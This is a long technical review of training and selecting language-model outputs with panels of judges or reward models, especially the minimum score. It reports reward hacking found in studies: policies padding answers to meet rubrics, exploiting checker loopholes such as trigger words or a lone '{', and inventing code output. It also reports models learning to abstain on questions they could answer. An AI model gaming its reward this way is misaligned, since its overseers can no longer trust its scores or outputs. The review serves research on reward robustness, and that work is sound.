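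| Correlation | Average shortfall of the minimum | Variance of the minimum | Variance of the mean | Large overrating, minimum | Large overrating, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16σ | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.04σ | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.90σ | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.74σ | 0.78 | 0.68 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.52σ | 0.89 | 0.84 | 5.3% | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

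At a correlation of 0.4 between judges, the minimum score greatly overrates responses nearly 90 times as often as it would if the judges were independent, while its average shortfall is only 23% smaller. The minimum still overrates responses much less often than the mean does, but part of that advantage comes from its lower scores overall, a shift that cancels out when responses to the same prompt are compared.

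The effective number of judges describes the precision of the mean and does not predict the minimum's bias. If nine judges gave numerical scores with the correlation that Kohli measured, their minimum would fall 1.16σ below the truth on average, the same as for five independent judges, but their mean would be only as precise as that of 2.18 independent judges. With 21 judges and a correlation of 0.36, the minimum would have the bias of nine or ten independent judges, and the mean would have the precision of 2.6. Adding correlated judges therefore keeps increasing the minimum's bias after it has almost stopped adding information.

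Correlation also makes the choice between the minimum and the mean matter less for ranking responses. The minimum of nine independent judges' scores has 3.2 times the variance of their mean. At Kohli's correlation, the ratio is only 1.3, because most of the remaining error is shared across judges and neither rule can remove shared error.

Shared error also limits how much averaging helps under selection. For the mean of five independent judges, each with an error SD of 1, the earlier bound on overrating in best-of-100 was 1.4 points. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the bound rises to 2.2 points, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1.9.

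### Agreement is not proof

As noted earlier, the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. The proof by Afrin and Shihab takes any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, adds it to every response's true quality and subtracts it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

The scores don't change, so neither does anything computed from them, including the judges' disagreement. For example, h could be high for concise answers and low for long ones. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the judges correctly prefer long answers or all overrate them.

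Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose five judges have no shared error and their own errors each have a variance of 1. A second panel of five has a shared error with a variance of 1, but the judges' own errors each have a variance of only 0.1. The variance between judges is on average a tenth as large in the second panel, but the error in its mean score has a variance of 1.02, compared with 0.20 for the first. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would get about five times as much error variance.

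How much to trust a unanimous verdict therefore depends on the task. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. But when an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts from Scarinci and colleagues' 21 judges, none needed correcting. Judges are less likely to make the same mistake when checking a product's color than when deciding whether one sentence implies another.

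### Checking the judges against something else

The outside evidence, which Afrin and Shihab call an *anchor*, can be human labels, an answer key or the results of running code. Errors in the anchor can be misleading because they make all the judges appear to be wrong together.

Suppose five judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the developer compares them with an anchor whose independent error also has a variance of 1. If the anchor scores a response 2 points too low, every judge appears to overrate it by an extra 2 points. These shared shifts make the judges' errors seem to have a correlation of 0.5, which would make the panel worth 1.67 independent judges instead of five.

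The opposite mistake can also happen if the anchor is another language model that shares the judges' error. Subtracting its score removes that error from the comparison, so a panel with a serious common weakness would appear to have independent errors.

Errors in the reference labels can also inflate the measured correlations. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of their labels, the error correlation for the ten open judges rose from 0.208 to at most 0.226. The effect was small because those judges were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. Bad labels have a larger effect when judges are accurate. If 2% of the labels were wrong, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.21 even if their real errors were independent. Label errors could therefore account for some of the 0.56 correlation measured for the frontier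 judges.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two anchors. They measure each judge's error against both, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the anchors' errors cancel on average, leaving the true covariance between the judges' errors. An answer key and a separate language model are more likely to meet this condition than two similar language models.

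Two trustworthy anchors are hard to find for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared two language-model anchors from different families and found that the anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the mathematics problems, they could use exact answers as one of the anchors, but 80 pairs of responses gave an error bound too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

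### When every judge uses an incomplete rubric

Judges can also share an error because they follow the same incomplete instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from ordinary judging mistakes. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with a rubric for each prompt. One judge set the reward in each run, either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, served as a reference panel.

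They tracked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected. With the weaker training judge, this *exploitation rate* rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

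On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup only once, but saw similar growth in exploitation when they repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

The weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both failed in similar ways. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted content that was merely on the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so they might share many weak points if combined in a panel.

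Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the reference judges to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On 7-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

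The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These results are consistent with the policy having learned to add material because the rubrics rewarded it, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the weights.

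Taking the minimum over more judges with the same rubric would not fix this. Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly ignores faults the rubric omits, so the lowest score can still be too high. Adding a judge without the rubric could help, because it can penalize padding and irrelevance. In this experiment, the judges without the rubric used the same three frontier models as the rubric-based panel, so changing the instructions alone reversed the verdict.

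## What happened when models were optimized against the lowest score?

In 2023, Coste and colleagues published the first systematic test of optimizing language models against the lowest score, and the method worked well in their experiments. Later tests, most of which used human preference data or exact answers, have been less favorable.

### Five reward models that differed only in their seeds

The design follows Gao and colleagues, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The reward models that scored the policy's responses had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. All of these models are small by today's standards.

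Coste and colleagues used the gold model to label the better of two responses for each of 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree, so the researchers ran their tests both with the original labels and with 25% of them reversed at random. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

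A developer could not have told in advance which of the five was safe to use alone. The one with the highest error on held-out preferences did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower error did.

The best-of-n experiments compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, with n as high as 12,500. With accurate labels, none of the three rules overoptimized. With noisy labels, using the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. All three rules still finished above the average single reward model, by about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with noisy ones.

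The rules also ended with similar results. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single reward model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Selecting by the mean had started to cause overoptimization, but this had reduced performance very little by n = 12,500.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the original model. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on the minimum score still overoptimized, though less than those trained on a single reward model. A small penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped this without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy and lowered its final quality.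 With noisy labels, training on the mean score worked best with a coefficient of 0.1.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered most for reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. In that setting, policies trained on the mean score beat policies trained on a single reward model only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. These rates varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single reward model was used to train the opposing policy.

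The reward models' disagreement helps explain the difference. During training on the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was finding responses that only some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Under all three rules, panels of four reward models did noticeably better than panels of three, but a fifth model usually added little. The authors expected diminishing returns beyond five. Independent normal errors would produce a more gradual pattern, because the variance of the minimum would fall from 0.56σ² with three judges to 0.49σ² with four and 0.45σ² with five.

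In sample answers to a question about the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated over and over that it is a major hub. The policy trained on the lowest score avoided the repetition but placed the airport 43 miles away, about three times the real distance.

### Human preferences and more varied reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion later the same year. They trained reward models for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. They used human preference data for the first two tasks and, for the third, a dataset that labels whether one text follows from another.

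They also varied the reward models more. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They built two kinds of five-member panel from these models. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* came from different pretraining runs, while the members of a *finetune ensemble* shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, like the models of Coste and colleagues.

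The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, but they often disagreed about which response was best. For the first two tasks, the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than 1 percentage point at every size. When two of the 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of the same 64 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

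In the same test, choosing the best of 64 summaries by one model's score raised that score by 2.21 points on average. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. An ensemble finetuned from one pretraining run therefore misses some shared errors that a separately pretrained model would catch.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared aggregation rules using a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator. The table shows how often the evaluator scored the response chosen by best-of-n higher than an ordinary response from the same policy. The panels are pretrain ensembles, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for conversations.

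| Task | Reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Conversation | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Conversation | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
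| Conversation | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

The paper judges the minimum inferior overall. The minimum was slightly ahead of the mean only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where the paper suggests that variance between models was a bigger problem. The paper also describes the differences between rules as generally small, which is fair for the win rates, but they are large compared with the benefit of using a panel. In the five rows where the mean was ahead, the minimum kept between 35% and 84% of the mean's improvement over a single model.

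The choice of ensemble could matter as much as the choice of aggregation rule. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, optimizing against the minimum of a pretrain ensemble gave a win rate of 88.3%, compared with 87.3% for the mean of a finetune ensemble. In conversation, the mean of the finetune ensemble did better, at 80.5% compared with 79.2%.

Eisenstein and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning with the minimum score. The most cautious rule they reported was the mean minus one standard deviation, which did not reliably prevent overoptimization. With the smallest pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from −0.33 to −0.96 under that rule and from −0.37 to −0.82 under the mean. With a single reward model, the score fell further, from −0.40 to −1.78.

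### Tricks that the whole panel rewarded

The paper then looks for ways in which policies changed without getting better when trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble or on each of its members alone.

- In conversations, the share of replies that contained a list rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected replies.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Human annotators had a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, which training greatly exaggerated.
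- News summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A vague summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the article.

The minimum does not protect against tricks that every member rewards, or against other shared errors. It might have helped somewhat with lists, because only three of the policies trained on single members reached the 50% level. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this.

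Pretraining the reward models separately was not enough to prevent these shared errors. The paper's explanation is that the models disagree mainly on borderline cases. On responses unlike anything in the training data, they can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward such responses, where the models can agree most even though their scores are least reliable.

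### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less about best-of-n than they seem to. The final scores for the mean and the minimum were within half a point of each other in the noisy test by Coste and colleagues, and within 2.4 points in the table above. Both studies also found that a panel usually beats a single reward model. They mainly disagree about whether a cautious rule can eliminate overoptimization.

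The labels are probably the main reason. Randomly reversed labels have no pattern for the reward models to learn, so the mistakes they cause depend partly on the seed and differ from model to model. Human preferences do have patterns, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, which every model can learn and apply too broadly. Taking the minimum score protects against mistakes that differ between models but not against mistakes they share.

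The evaluators also differed. The gold model of Coste and colleagues both produced the training labels and graded the results, so any quirk in its scoring counted as true quality. If it gave lists higher scores, a policy that wrote more lists would count as better. The main evaluator of Eisenstein and colleagues had a related weakness, because it was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. They therefore added a second evaluator, a prompted version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on those preferences. It showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the first.

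The studies also differed in how strongly they optimized. Best-of-12,500 can move the output distribution by up to 8.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence), compared with 3.2 for best-of-64 and 2.5 for best-of-32. At the two smaller sample sizes, there is less overoptimization for the minimum to prevent, so its extra noise is more likely to decide the comparison. In reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues optimized harder. They trained roughly to convergence, for 20,000 steps on the conversation and Reddit tasks, while Coste and colleagues usually stopped at 3,000, although an extended run of 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty stayed stable.

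The source of diversity does not explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues used reward models that shared a pretrained model, and panels of that kind did worse in the other study. If diversity were the deciding factor, their results should have been the less favorable ones.

### Reinforcement learning with human preference data

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) partly fills the gap left by Eisenstein and colleagues by training policies on the minimum using human preferences. Fu and Xue mainly studied a different method, which trains a reward model with several specialized parts and then merges them into one ordinary network. For comparison, they trained four ordinary reward models with different seeds and ran PPO on the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. All of these models had 1.1 billion parameters.

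The paper compared each of the three rules with two versions of its own method, but did not compare the rules with one another. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses.

| Rule used in training | Wins against first version | Losses | Wins against second version | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.1% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Variance penalty | 9.6% | 16.5% | 13.7% | 23.9% |
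| Minimum | 9.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 28.3% |

The minimum did worst against both opponents, and the mean did best. Fu and Xue used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which had worked for the minimum in the earlier PPO experiments, so the penalty did not obviously put it at a disadvantage. The evidence is indirect, because a model that beats a common opponent more often than another model does could still lose to that model head to head.

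### An audit with exact answers

Testing on mathematics problems avoids relying on an unreliable evaluator. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab took five learned reward models, three of them from one family, and formed all 31 possible panels, from single judges to the full five. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They reserved 120 problems for the final test and used the other 200 to fit the rules and estimate the size of the judges' errors.

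The table shows how many of the 120 test problems had a correct answer selected, using all five judges and all 32 candidates.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen in advance | 9 |
| CARE, which models errors shared by the judges | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize error variance | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

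The minimum beat the mean by one test problem. The 95% confidence interval reported for a lead of this size runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that either rule is better. Detecting a true difference this small would take roughly 1,500 test problems.

The rules did differ in how much they inflated the score of the selected answer. Afrin and Shihab measured this after removing constant offsets, which do not affect the selection. The best single judge inflated the score by 0.104 more than the mean did. The minimum also inflated it more than the mean, and the variance-minimizing weights were the only alternative to the mean that did not. The minimum's result fits the earlier calculation that its error varies more than the mean's.

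Using a panel of judges made a clearer difference than the choice of rule for combining their scores. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel's mean score raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced score inflation by 0.107.

The audit covers only one task and one model's answers, and that model solves just 3% of items. For 59% of the prompts, none of the 32 candidates was correct, so no rule could have picked a correct one. Best-of-32 is also mild optimization, like the best-of-n tests of Eisenstein and colleagues, and the policy did not adapt to the judges.

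The judges may also have been too similar for the rule to matter much. In a separate test by the same authors, four of these five reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of about 0.56. The test used another reward model as the reference, and errors in that reference may have raised the estimated correlation.

### Training directly on the minimum of two checks

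*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train policies on the minimum of two pass/fail checks. One check tested whether the answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The other was either a brevity check, which passed responses under 200 tokens, or a deliberately flawed check, which passed any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The checks measured different things and made no random errors, so this experiment tests the minimum without judge noise.

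The paper compared the minimum of the two checks with their average and with its own rule, which gives nothing for a wrong answer, half credit for a correct answer that fails the second check, and full credit for a correct answer that passes it. The table shows the share of held-out problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answer, 1.7B model | Negative answer, 4B model |
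|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Average of both checks | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Minimum of both checks | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Correctness first | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

With the brevity check, the minimum did no better than the average. Both produced policies that wrote about nine tokens, just enough to guess an answer. Under the minimum, a short wrong answer earns nothing, but neither does a long correct one, and the untrained models wrote nearly 500 tokens on average. Only 0.6% of the smaller model's responses were both correct and short, so all eight responses in a group would fail about 95% of the time. Guessing was an easier way to earn an occasional reward than learning to write short solutions.

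The minimum rewards responses that are both correct and short, but training on it produced fewer of them than training on the correctness-first rule. The share was 12.5% versus 16.4% for the smaller model and 20.5% versus 33.2% for the larger one. The correctness-first rule gave half credit for a long correct answer, which let the policy learn to solve the problems first and shorten its solutions later.

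The flawed check and the other check could never both pass on the 95% of problems with a non-negative answer, so every response to those problems received zero. The policy could learn nothing from them and was not penalized for answering them with a negative number. The smaller model still improved from 14.0% to 38.7%, apparently by learning from the remaining 5%. The larger model ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time and solved almost no problems. Testing this reward on the smaller model first would not have revealed the collapse.

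The minimum has done better with graded scores. It beat the mean in the medical experiment by Montero and colleagues. One likely reason is that they standardized each criterion's scores first, so responses could still receive different rewards when none met every criterion.

### No direct test found with several prompted judges

Searches of research literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a policy on the lowest score from several prompted language models judging the same quality. The closest examples, including the one by Montero and colleagues, use the lowest score across different criteria.

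Researchers have trained policies on panels of prompted judges without using the lowest score as the reward. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with panels and either averaged the ratings, used the judges' probabilities for each rating, or dropped disputed cases. *EvoLM* compared five ways of combining five small judges, including averaging and majority voting, but the best policy was trained on a single judge's scores. It averaged 69.3% across a set of benchmarks, compared with 66.2% to 67.7% for the policies trained on panels. According to the paper, the likely cause is that the added judges used the scoring scale differently.

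The results for learned reward models may not carry over to prompted judges. The larger prompted panels described earlier had error correlations between 0.21 and 0.39, lower than the 0.56 estimated for Afrin and Shihab's reward models. The choice of rule matters more when judges' errors are less correlated, as calculated earlier. A training run on prompted judges could therefore show a larger difference between the two rules than the audit did, and the difference could favor either rule.

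## Is a reward that errs low safer than one that errs high?

Taking the minimum of the judges' scores makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. This is a good trade if rewarding a bad response does more harm in training than failing to reward a good one. That may not always be true, because a model whose correct answers to one kind of question are repeatedly rejected could learn to stop answering those questions.

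An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out, so errors matter only when they raise or lower the rewards of some responses relative to others.

### Training on the lowest or the highest score

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argued that underrating does less harm than overrating. Their reward model has five output heads on one shared network. Each head gives a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the score from the least uncertain head is the *nominal* reward. The training objective combines it with the worst case:

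objective = λ × average nominal reward + (1 − λ) × lowest average reward under any head

Both parts also include the usual KL penalty. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 gives the pure worst case, which Yan and colleagues considered too cautious and too dependent on how well the heads represent the real uncertainty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. After 800 steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.4% higher with λ = 0.4 than with ordinary training, and 2.0% higher with λ = 0.6.

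One experiment compared underrating with overrating by training a model on either the lowest or the highest of the five scores. Training on the lowest score gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The model improved more slowly at first on some tasks, but training on the highest score eventually made it worse. Training on the mean gave results between the two and also led to a decline late in training.

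If the heads' errors were independent and symmetric, the lowest and highest scores would rank responses equally well, because their errors would be mirror images. The difference therefore suggests that the policy was exploiting errors, which is easier under the maximum because only one head, rather than all five, has to score a bad response too high. This evidence is modest, because two equally good methods would split 16 independent benchmarks at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. These benchmarks also weren't independent, since they all tested the same trained models.

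Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt usually has several good responses, so a policy that misses one can still find another. But a policy that is rewarded for a bad response gets no signal to look for a better one. This argument assumes that the judges accept at least some of the good responses.

In another experiment, replacing the scores with random numbers lowered most benchmark results, but the drop was smaller when the reward was the minimum of the random scores than when it was the random scores themselves. The minimum varies less, so it is closer to a constant reward, from which the policy learns nothing. GRPO would remove this benefit because it rescales the rewards in each group.

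*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found overrating more harmful than underrating. In its experiments, agents trained to follow instructions did worse with an extra reward that made false acceptances than with no extra reward. Later work has supported the view that overrating is dangerous, but not that the minimum is better than the mean. In Fu and Xue's experiments, for example, the mean did best and the minimum worst.

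### When the true reward is known exactly

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task for *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* in which they could compute the true reward of every response. The task uses sets of rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The policy has to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is highest for an explanation that cites every feature needed and no others.

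A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several deliberately degraded judges. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Judge used in training | Direction of its average error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, version 1 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
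| Ignores irrelevant features, version 2 | Too high | 0.692 |
| 5% noise | Too low | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Too low | 0.641 |
| Uses outdated rules | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |

Version 1 checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. The policy exploited it by padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the judge's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Version 2 measures how many of the necessary features an explanation cites, and the policy exploited it the same way.

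The noisy judges randomly misread which features an explanation cited. The two higher noise levels left the policy about as bad as padding did, so Arunkumar and colleagues understate their effect when they say that noise only "dilutes" learning because the policy found no trick to exploit. At the 15% level, the judge misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations.

Their claim that overrating is worse concerns the harm per ranking mistake. They fitted the loss of true score, compared with training on the exact reward, to

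loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the probability that the judge prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed at all. β was 1.81 for judges that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. The ratio is 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 7.3.

The judge with outdated rules scored explanations too low by the widest margin in the table, but it did no measurable harm because it still ranked them nearly correctly. None of the judges had errors that were all false rejections. The noisy judges' scores were too low on average, but these judges could also credit an explanation for a feature it had not cited.

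Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several training settings. The version 1 judge lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The loss was smaller than before, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The ratio was now 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). The direction of the effect therefore replicated more consistently than its size. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and the task is unusual. Their advice is to "bias pessimistic when forced to choose".

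### Adding errors to a perfect checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic, one kind at a time. With no errors added, their models went from solving about 20% of problems to about 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning |
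| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to near zero |

The policies avoided the false rejections by changing how they wrote their answers. When the checker rejected English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

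The two trigger words had different effects because policies learned different habits along with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and made up the output. In the milder cases, using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to keep accuracy from leveling off early, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

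The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accuracy leveled off when the reward accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one. Accepting them on only one side did more harm, even though it halved the range of wrong answers that passed.

When errors are purely random, false rejections and false acceptances differ less in how much harm they do. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured its average accuracy over six benchmarks. The average was 48.4% with no added errors, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. Rad and colleagues also found false acceptances somewhat more harmful.

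Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied random errors on school mathematics in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* and reached the opposite conclusion, but their fitted equations do not support it. For their larger model, the equation predicts that 30% false acceptances would raise final accuracy by 8.5 points and that 30% false rejections would raise it by 7.8. For the smaller model, it predicts losses of 6.1 points from false acceptances and 2.1 from false rejections. They ran each setting only once.

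False rejections can also lower the final result. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct programs, and the model stopped improving at a lower level, possibly because it had abandoned correct algorithms that it later needed for other problems. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based check has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting false rejections in this way raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation, so they were not random.

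### Which loopholes does a policy find?

A policy can exploit a false acceptance only if it sometimes writes the wrongly accepted response. In Zhang's experiment, for example, weak software tests passed many wrong programs, but the policy did not learn to write more of them.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which loophole a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of worthless response that some judges accept as correct, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each one they calculated its *exposure*:

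exposure = responses per training step × how often the policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

A loophole's exposure is the number of rewards it is expected to earn per step at the start of training. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first one it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a loophole with an exposure below 1.92. The untrained policy almost never wrote loophole responses (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first had to add them to its fine-tuning data.

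Overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety. One judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A less accurate judge (93.3%) accepted "{" on only 13%, and the policy exploited it in one run of three.

These results support requiring unanimity, although Lyu and colleagues used one judge at a time. One of their judges, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 responses on at most 0.4% of problems. With 256 responses per step, a unanimous panel that included xVerify would keep the exposure of each loophole at about 1 or less, even if the policy wrote only that response.

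Requiring unanimity can strengthen the incentive to exploit a loophole that all the judges share. In the main runs, the policies exploited loopholes only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward, so an accepted trick gets a large advantage. A strict panel also makes rewards scarce. If the share of accepted responses in a GRPO group falls from 50% to 10%, the advantage of each accepted response triples.

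### How eleven rejections removed a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that false rejections can do lasting harm. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge accepted the answer more than half the time.

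At their default thresholds, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. A Qwen judge then accepted an answer only if it put the probability of being correct above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

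The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. The untrained Llama policy answered 12 of these correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before, compared with 1% for capitals of present-day states.

The policy could still produce the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined.

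They tested whether those 12 verdicts were responsible by building an artificial judge that copied another judge's rejections and differed only in its verdicts on these 12 answers. The table shows how many capitals of former states the policies declined to give after training, out of those they had answered correctly before.

| Rejected, out of 12 | Declined by Llama | Declined by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
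| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The judge's strictness explains part of the loss, since the Llama policy declined 31% of the capitals questions even when the judge accepted all 12 answers. But the effect was as clear with a more lenient judge, which accepted about as many answers as an answer key would. With that judge, rejecting the 12 answers raised the share of capitals questions the policy declined from 5% to 90%. Its overall rate of saying "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer watching only that rate would have missed the problem.

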